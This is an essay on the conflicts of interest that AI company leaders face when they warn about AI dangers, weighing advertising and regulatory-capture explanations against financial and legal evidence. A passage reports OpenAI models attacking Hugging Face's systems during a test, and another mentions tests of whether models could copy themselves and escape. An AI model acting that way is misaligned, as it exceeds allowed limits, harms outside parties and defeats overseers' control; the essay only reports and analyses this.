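# Conflicts of interest when AI company leaders warn about the dangers of AI

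## What AI executives have warned of and what they stand to gain

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say publicly that their technology could put many people out of work, help criminals carry out large cyberattacks or cause human extinction. The three who appear most often in the debate are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also gain money, influence or standing from the technology, so they have a conflict of interest when they warn about its dangers.

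A conflict of interest is a situation in which a personal or financial interest could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the idea its usual form in a 1993 article on doctors and medical researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He distinguished the primary interest, which a professional's judgement ought to serve (such as a patient's health or the validity of a study), from secondary interests such as income or fame. There is usually nothing wrong with having secondary interests, but they become a problem when they influence a judgement more than they should, and outsiders can rarely see how much influence they had. A surgeon who owns shares in the maker of the hip joint she recommends has a conflict even if she would have chosen the same joint anyway, so pointing out the conflict does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

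When an executive warns about AI, the primary interest is the public's need for an accurate account of the danger. Anything the executive gains or loses by the warning is a secondary interest, and it could lead them to understate the danger as easily as to exaggerate it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its chief executive formally serves more than one interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, explains that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

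### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

Warnings from AI executives became prominent in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading companies signed it. In May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, along with more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

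Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had voiced such fears only in private. He had kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, but this also meant that signing committed nobody to anything. The statement was about extinction. The broader term "existential risk" also includes a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which several of the later warnings describe.

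By 2025 Amodei was also predicting that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he explained that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as the systems grew more powerful. The same year he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Warnings about cyberattacks became more prominent in 2026. Anthropic now lets only vetted organisations use Mythos, a version of its most capable model for work such as cybersecurity, and it told prospective investors that people could misuse AI to attack computer systems or design biological weapons.

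The warnings reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole industry to slow down; Altman and Hassabis supported the call, as the Hindustan Times reported. Amodei continued to warn of the dangers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, citing misuse, economic disruption and loss of control. He promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

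### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

These warnings differ in what they imply about the product. An executive who predicts that AI will do the work of half the junior staff in an office is also telling customers that it works. One who admits that nobody knows how to keep a future model under control is describing a defect. An interest in selling AI can therefore lead an executive to talk more about job losses than about losing control of the technology.

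Amodei's largest financial interest is his stock. He holds about 237 million shares after the initial public offering (IPO), according to the amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth roughly $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $26.5 billion at the first day's opening price of $111.50. He owns 3.2% of the Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, but a little under 2% of all the company's shares, because partners such as Amazon and Google hold another class of stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described a stake of about 2% as one of the smallest held by a founder-chief executive going public in recent decades. All seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. If Amodei keeps the pledge,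 he will still have nearly $4 billion at the offer price. Owning stock gives him a reason to say whatever raises the share price, but whether loud or quiet warnings do that is an empirical question.

Control of the company is a separate interest, and Anthropic has split it from ownership. A company of the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profit. A majority of the board answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The arrangement mostly removes one reason for Amodei to stay silent about extinction, because outside shareholders who dislike his warnings cannot outvote him.

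Altman's financial interest is harder to assess. He owns no direct equity in OpenAI, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* put his salary at around $76,000 a year and the stake of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at nearly $30 billion. But in May 2026 a document in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest holding listed in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) is $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with power in the future. Altman testified that he had recused himself from that deal on both sides. Also in May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about his investments and noted that Brockman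 holds a share of Altman's family fund. Holdings like these pay best if AI companies keep buying energy and computing power, so they give Altman a reason to avoid warnings that would slow construction, but little reason to keep quiet about how powerful AI will become.

In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), Altman calls his lack of equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he does the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". A secondary interest in Thompson's sense need not be financial, and a person who wants influence over how a technology develops has a reason to speak loudly about it. Hassabis has a different kind of conflict because he works for Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic and also owns a large stake in it. *Anthropic Filing Projects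 Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the projected stakes after the offering.

Anthropic also needs to raise money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the company took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with much of that spending running to 2045. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of stock to business partners raised another $26 billion. Investors who supply such sums want to hear that the market is enormous. In the prospectus Anthropic in effect put it at $40 trillion, a figure that Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* traces to an estimate of what the world's knowledge workers produced in 2025. The warning about office jobs and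 the pitch to investors rest on much the same forecast, so fundraising gives the company a reason to publicise that forecast while saying little about anything that might oblige it to stop selling. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played the danger down "quite a lot".

Leaders who sell their own shares have a stronger financial interest, because the price on the day of the sale matters to them. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the final price. Together, their shares account for nearly all of the roughly 24 million that existing holders sold. The founders must wait up to 365 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Sellers have reason to avoid frightening buyers just before a sale, so the timing of Amodei's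 September essay, about two months before the listing, complicates any simple account of his motives. Altman has ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, so he has had no such date to consider.

Loud warnings mostly help an AI company recruit. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so a good researcher is worth a great deal to it. Some of the people it wants to hire believe that AI could be catastrophic, and they will more readily join a company whose chief executive says the same. The effect is hard to measure, and warnings can also work against the company, since staff who take them seriously may decide, as Coxon did, that they should not be building AI at all.

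Whether an AI executive gains from warning customers depends on whose model the warning is about. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), citing an interview with *Fortune*, reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic's work on safety has helped it commercially because businesses want models they can understand and control. Businesses are the company's main source of revenue, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. A seller in that position gains from saying that AI in general is dangerous and that his own company is careful, but not from saying that Claude itself might misbehave in a customer's systems.

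Regulation can also help or hurt the executives who warn of danger. In 2023 Altman backed a government licence for makers of the most advanced models, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Some observers saw Amodei's call for strict rules in 2026 as an attempt to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with the paid access that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Rules that burden rivals give an executive a reason to warn more loudly. But a government that believes the warnings may act against the person who gave them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its most advanced models to comply with a US export control directive, and did not get clearance to restore them until the end of the month. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, under political pressure of its own, proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company,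 worth about $42.6 billion (summarised in Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

Legal liability is the clearest reason for an executive to keep quiet about AI's dangers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) notes that Anthropic faces a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Because the groups allege that the developers knew, they could use any public warning as evidence. The S-1 filing is an exception, because US securities law lets investors sue if a company leaves out a material risk. A company's lawyers therefore want the dangers described there, even if they would prefer that executives not discuss them in public.

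Reputation is the least predictable of these interests. An executive who warns can look responsible to researchers and officials, and one who has warned since 2023 would look foolish to them if he stopped without a reason. The wider public may react differently. Axios observed that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before the IPO. Americans were already souring on AI over jobs and electricity bills.

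### Sincerity, gain and truth

Arguments about the warnings often conflate whether the speaker believes what he says, whether he gains by saying it, and whether it is true. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fail will profit from the repair, and he may or may not believe what he says. Neither his profit nor his belief shows whether he is right. The homeowner can find that out only by having the roof inspected.

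Whether an executive's warning is sincere, whether he gains from it, and whether it is true are separate questions that need different evidence. What he said in private, or before he had a company, helps show whether he is sincere. Accounts and share registers help show what he stands to gain. Judging whether the warning is true takes tests of the models and research by people who have no stake in the answer. Showing that Amodei has billions of dollars in Anthropic stock establishes that he has an interest, but not that he is lying or mistaken. Showing that he has feared AI for years establishes that he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong, and their interest may be the reason, because motivated reasoning can lead people to sincerely believe what suits them.

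What a speaker stands to gain still matters to a listener who cannot check the claim and has to decide how far to trust the speaker. She can look for the same claim from someone with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely. He signed the extinction statement and has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. The sceptics' financial interests matter too. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was leading AI research at Meta when the statement appeared without his signature. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which sells chips to China, when he publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for wanting to restrict those exports.

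Four views of the executives' warnings dominate the debate. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The second is that they are a way to win rules that favour the largest companies and to draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. The third, held by the executives' defenders, is that the executives mean what they say, feared AI before they had anything to sell, and see evidence that outsiders do not. The fourth is that the conflict of interest leads executives to say less about AI's dangers than they know.

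## The view that warnings advertise the product

Critics who call the warnings advertising often borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech. In a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", he used it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts exaggerated claims about what a technology can do and objects only to the consequences. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI that cannot do what its makers claim, gives the example of US senator Jeff Merkley, who feared that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. His alarm supported the makers' claim that software can read emotions at all.

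Vinsel's complaint was mainly about critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which he faults progressive academics for studying the newest inventions while neglecting technologies that already do harm. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, applies Vinsel's term to people inside AI companies. Unlike a senator who helps a product's makers by accident when he overrates it, an executive benefits from overrating his own product. Even Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

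### How danger becomes a selling point

Several critics have each made part of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Danger implies power, because software that could end civilisation must be able to do a great deal else.
2. Power justifies the price of the product, the value of the company and the capital it asks for.
3. A maker who admits the danger looks trustworthy.
4. Customers and investors buy so as not to be left behind.

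Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokingly infers power from danger, saying that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some of your emails. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, record a related taunt, "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have. Software that might become too clever is a nicer problem for a company than software that gets facts wrong.

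The inference does not work for every danger. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. Nobody would admire the trucks for that, because catching fire is a defect. A warning about AI makes the product look impressive only if the harm comes from the software being too capable, as in most accounts of extinction.

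Commentators have focused most on the idea that a product's apparent power attracts capital. Brian Phillips, quoted by the blog ayjay (2026), wrote that a product that makes life a bit easier "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch", but that an invention that could destroy humanity is. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that tales of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors. According to Mint's *AI doomsaying*, AI companies have too few examples of quick business returns to show the public before their stock market listings, and frightening stories get more attention than cheerful ones.

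The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, "a pitch deck too". Amodei published the essay in January 2026, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is weak evidence that the essay was a pitch, because investors seldom settle so large a sum in 17 days. Anthropic was also seeking tens of billions more within months, so almost any essay would have appeared near a funding round. The essay's content is better evidence, because a worried citizen and an investor can both take from it that AI is the most consequential technology in history.

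Admitting a danger can also win trust. The columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, cites studies going back to the 1940s in which people argued more persuasively when they conceded weaknesses in their case. Exame's *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026) goes further, arguing that whoever confesses the danger becomes both the creator and the guardian of the technology. Buyers who believe dangerous AI is coming anyway may prefer to get it from the people who worry about it most.

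The evidence is weakest for the last step, that fear of being left behind makes people buy. Talking Points Memo, a US political news site, describes venture investing in Silicon Valley as driven by fear of missing out. Business customers are worried too. In February, Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reported a survey in which the heads of Fortune 500 companies ranked AI and "new technology" as the top risk to their industry. But the survey does not show that warnings from AI executives caused the fear, or that the fear led anyone to buy. AI was already unsettling share prices, which would worry chief executives even if they had never heard Amodei's warnings.

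### Why the speakers need not be lying

On this view, a warning can advertise the product even if the executive who gives it is sincere. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, speak "in good faith". Serazio thinks talk of doomsday helps sell AI, "intentional or not". In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth of super-smart men, and suspects that they have come to believe it.

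Proof that a leader's warnings are sincere does not refute the view that they advertise the product. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) dismisses the charge that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales, because he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the charge appeared. The gift is good evidence that Musk meant what he said, but it does not show whether his warnings also increased sales.

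An honest fear about AI can work as advertising without anyone planning it. Suppose a dozen founders sincerely hold different beliefs about AI, and investors back the few whose beliefs make the technology sound momentous. Some years later, those few run the largest companies and give the most interviews. They have said only what they believe, but investors have determined which beliefs the public hears by choosing whom to fund.

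Seymour adds that people who think AI could kill everyone see the danger as a reason to build it, so that careful people develop it before careless ones do. He sums this up as "The risk is the justification", and notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind.

Calling a warning hype, however, implies that it exaggerates, and Seymour needs a separate argument for that. He argues that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's "goals" are describing regularities in its behaviour, and the extinction story rests on mistaking these regularities for real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

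Seymour reads the most alarming incident of 2026 in the same way, according to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). During a test in July, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, so Seymour thinks they did what OpenAI had set them up to do and did not rebel. Even if he is right that they did not rebel, they still attacked a company outside the test. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that some dangers, such as people using AI to make biological weapons, do not depend on an all-powerful machine. An accurate warning may still help to sell the product, but it is not criti-hype.

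### Job losses as threat and promise

When a warning is about jobs, people don't have to infer from AI's danger that it is powerful, because the harm comes from the product doing what its makers say it will do. Amodei warned in May 2025, and again in January 2026, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, as Olson reported in The Straits Times. Such forecasts threaten junior analysts but appeal to their employers, who could cut their wage bills. Some advertisers now make that appeal directly. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) describes billboards and bus stop advertisements in San Francisco that urge companies to "STOP HIRING HUMANS".

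In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow said AI companies promise investors that a boss who replaces a worker with AI will keep half of the worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. On a salary of $60,000, each would get $30,000 a year. Doctorow believes this promise is why large investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars. Employers can profit from predictions of mass unemployment even if the software disappoints, because they can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, according to Internazionale's summary of Seymour's argument.

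Yet people who do not sell AI models make similar predictions. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said in 2025 that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", according to Raw Story's *‘What if they’re right?’*. Amodei's forecast covers only entry-level jobs. Farley may also have an interest in making such a prediction, such as preparing staff for cuts or pleasing shareholders, but he is not advertising a chatbot. Other chief executives told Fortune (2026) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that they expected AI to take jobs more slowly than Amodei did.

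Labour data from early 2026 showed little of the predicted job loss. The US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in several countries, in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. A Fortune (2026) article compared the finding with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Olson also cites a March briefing by the advisory firm Oxford Economics, which found that hiring in the information sector, one of the most exposed to AI, had risen alongside layoffs. Altman himself complained of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

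These figures count against the idea that AI had destroyed jobs on a large scale by the spring of 2026. They do not refute Amodei's forecast, which runs for several more years and concerns entry-level workers. A company that stops hiring graduates may still report no change in total employment. Suleyman's prediction will be easier to check, because his 18 months end in August 2027.

### Why ask for a slowdown?

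The advertising view explains vague talk of enormous power better than it explains requests to slow down. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, accepts that talk of extinction might make a product sound too powerful to go without, but he wrote, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." Politicians used the warnings of September 2026 to call for hearings and pauses while the companies needed faster growth to justify their valuations.

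Kantrowitz was writing about employees, whose interests can differ from their employer's. He notes that a whistleblower can look forward to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. His objection is stronger when the speaker is a chief executive, because a chief executive who asks the whole industry to slow down, as Amodei did that month, is proposing that his own company sell its next product later. Kantrowitz also feared harm to the companies' listings. Anthropic still listed in November, though nobody knows what its shares would have fetched without the warnings.

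The economist Noah Smith agrees that the message repels customers. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he compares the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave oven will paralyse the buyer's family and might destroy the human race. The industry's spending on marketing supports him. In January 2026, Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* reported that Microsoft's AI division and Nvidia had just hired chief marketing officers, and took the hires as a sign that AI had an image problem.

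AI companies' paid advertisements mostly show everyday life. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. An OpenAI campaign described in Mother Jones' *How chatbot ads distort reality* (2026) shows a young man cooking pasta for a date, another struggling to do a pull-up, and two teenagers trying to fix their father's truck.

Critics can answer that the companies address different audiences. Talking Points Memo concedes that years of talk about lost jobs and extinction have damaged AI's reputation, but calls the talk an investment strategy. Investors want to hear that the technology will overturn whole industries, even if people choosing a chatbot want help with everyday tasks such as making dinner. This reply makes the view more plausible by narrowing it to investors and perhaps large corporate customers, but it does not fully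 answer Kantrowitz, because a pause on building data centres would hurt investors most.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that most of the alarmed people inside the industry do not want AI halted or slowed, but want the public to accept it as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. That fits an executive who warns of extinction and then asks for more computing power. It fits less well with the July 2026 letter on "deliberately pacing" AI development, which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026).

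But the letter asked the US government to support tools for pacing, and Amodei's September essay addressed its appeal to the whole industry. Neither request obliges a company to slow down alone, so a critic can still say that companies risk little by asking. A company that gave up revenue before its rivals agreed to do the same would be much harder to accuse of advertising.

### What would count against the view

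Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and concluded there is no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, has his own interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their argument shows that critics have not proved the claim, but the claim could still be true, and their funding figure predates the far larger sums of 2026.

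The view also risks being impossible to disprove, because if a boast, a warning and a plea for restraint all count as advertising, nothing an executive says can be evidence against it. A testable version has to predict which warnings a company will avoid. A company that uses warnings as advertising should publicise dangers that suggest its products are very capable and keep quiet about those that suggest they are badly made. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which Fortune also reported, fits that prediction badly, because it describes something the company does not know how to do. However, Hubinger is not the chief executive, and it would be stronger evidence against the view if Amodei regularly told customers about such failings in Claude itself.

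Another test is how buyers respond. If customers cancelled contracts and investors withdrew after each prominent warning, the warnings would be failing as advertisements, whatever the company leaders intended.

Anthropic's prospectus provides a partial test of the advertising view, because the company wrote it for people deciding whether to buy shares. If the danger of extinction were a pitch to investors, the company would have had good reason to emphasize it there. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down that danger, and the company based its estimate of the market on the value of office work. On this evidence, the advertising view explains the warnings about jobs much better than the warnings about extinction.

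## The view that warnings serve to win favourable rules and divert attention

Critics suspect AI executives of warning about extinction to win protective rules from governments and to keep attention off present harms. Such warnings may serve these purposes even if they are a poor way to sell shares. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects both charges but calls the one about rules the most popular of the cynical explanations. According to that explanation, if AI is unsafe, a government may trust only a few well-connected companies to build it.

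### Why a company might want regulation

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. People usually trace the idea to an article the Chicago economist George Stigler published in 1971, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the 1971 article.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, asked why the US limited oil imports, at a cost to consumers of about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. He answered that refiners would have to share a cash subsidy with every new firm, so an established industry prefers rules that keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Rules can also handicap a rival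 without banning it. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Stigler explained what an industry wants from the state. Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how an industry can get it with the public's support. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some feared he would succeed. He illustrated the reason in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the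 law, and regulators like it because it is easy to administer.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in June 2023, casting chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) describes a similar alliance, with Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk on the same side as the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but an AI executive can both fear the technology and profit from the rule, so knowing who supports a rule is little help in judging their motives.

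A rule that enriches a company can also do some good. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness whoever profits from it. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, makes the same point about drugs and banks in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the cost of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Both sets of rules may still have protected the public. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise warns against concluding from Stigler that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

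### How a cost can become an advantage

If a safety rule cost every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. If both firms normally kept 15% of revenue as profit, the rule would take two thirds of the small firm's profit and less than 0.1% of the large firm's.

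The large firm can even profit from the rule. If the rule closes two of its small competitors and the firm takes over their $100 million of sales at the same profit margin, it earns an extra $15 million, three times what the rule costs it. An executive who expects this result has a reason to support a rule that his own company will have to obey.

Large companies gain this advantage only if every developer pays the same amount for tests. If developers had to pay in proportion to the number or size of their models, the burden would fall more evenly. A $5 million cost also wouldn't deter a serious challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the challenger would need billions of dollars for computing before it had a model to test. Paperwork is a much greater threat to start-ups and university laboratories than to Meta.

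A licensing requirement or a compulsory slowdown could hold back even a rich competitor. Townhall complains that the slowdown Amodei wants would apply to everyone, which would "cement" the position of the companies already on top. That would depend on how a government wrote the rule. If every company had to improve its models at the same reduced rate, the leading companies would stay ahead. But a ceiling on how capable any model may be would stop them first and let the others catch up. A leading company that wanted protection would therefore ask for the limit on speed and oppose the ceiling.

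### Altman's licence and his critics

The proposal that best fits Stigler's theory is one Altman made to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Licensing gives the state direct control over who may enter a market, although Altman told the senators he did not want to slow small start-ups or open-source developers.

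Congress did not create the agency, and by May 2025 Altman was telling another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. If he had wanted licensing mainly to protect OpenAI from competition, he would have had more reason to support it in 2025, when cheap Chinese open-weight models had begun to compete with OpenAI's. His change of mind suggests that he was following the political mood in Washington more than a plan to exclude rivals, but it also makes his earlier request look less like a firm conviction.

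Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models. He said they were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would harm those models. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google. His departure is hard to reconcile with a plot by large companies, but it is weak evidence about Altman's motives.

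David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had written in an essay that he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it, and had compared current systems to mysterious creatures. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei issued a statement listing points on which Anthropic agreed with the administration and denying that it wanted to harm small companies. Sacks had inferred a plan from an effect, more state regulation. Anthropic openly supported some of that regulation, but a company that sincerely feared AI would have done the same.

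Critics repeated the charge after the warnings of September 2026. In NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, Ng calls the warnings a new "wave of PR" that probably has the same purposes as before, publicity and influence over regulation. He accepts that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, but objects to the talk of extinction. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, was harsher. Asianet Newsable reported that he told CNBC the AI companies had "no moats around their business whatsoever", meaning no lasting advantages to keep competitors away, and were trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would lead to regulation.

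Eisman's explanation fits a company that fears for its position. It is harder to apply to May 2023, when Altman asked for licensing even though few competitors had a model as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Such fear does not explain much if strong companies also ask for regulation.

The industry's largest companies also disagree about whether they want a slowdown. According to Asianet Newsable, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. A critic can fit both positions into the theory, because Nvidia profits when everyone builds quickly and Meta has been trying to catch up. Musk's position is harder to explain. He endorsed Amodei's call, even though he founded his AI company, xAI, only in 2023 and so had as much reason as Zuckerberg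 to oppose a rule that would keep the leaders in front.

The accusers have conflicts of interest too. Sacks made his career investing in start-ups, and Ng runs a fund that creates new AI companies, so both would suffer from rules that burden small firms. But Ng also joined the board of Amazon in 2024, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so he also has an interest in Anthropic's success.

### Whether exempting small firms answers the charge

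AI companies usually reply that the rules they support leave small firms alone, which is a sound answer to the complaint that paperwork will crush start-ups. Amodei's statement after the quarrel with Sacks cited California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic had backed and which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a threshold like that, the $50 million firm in the example would pay nothing. A firm just over the threshold would be worst affected, because the $5 million would be 1% of its revenue. That is a hundred times the share that the $50 billion firm pays, but it would seldom put a company out of business.

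Other exemptions may not last. Some laws set a fixed threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, and more developers can afford to reach it each year as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could also extend the rules to firms now below a threshold if they decide that small models are dangerous. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the largest models in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised ones could prove just as disruptive, as Swoboda and colleagues recount.

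An exemption based on revenue also does little to address Ng's 2023 complaint. Many small firms build their products on open-weight models that much larger companies release for free. If a law made a large developer responsible for everything others did with such a model, the developer might stop releasing it. The small firms would then lose their supplier, even though the law did not apply to them.

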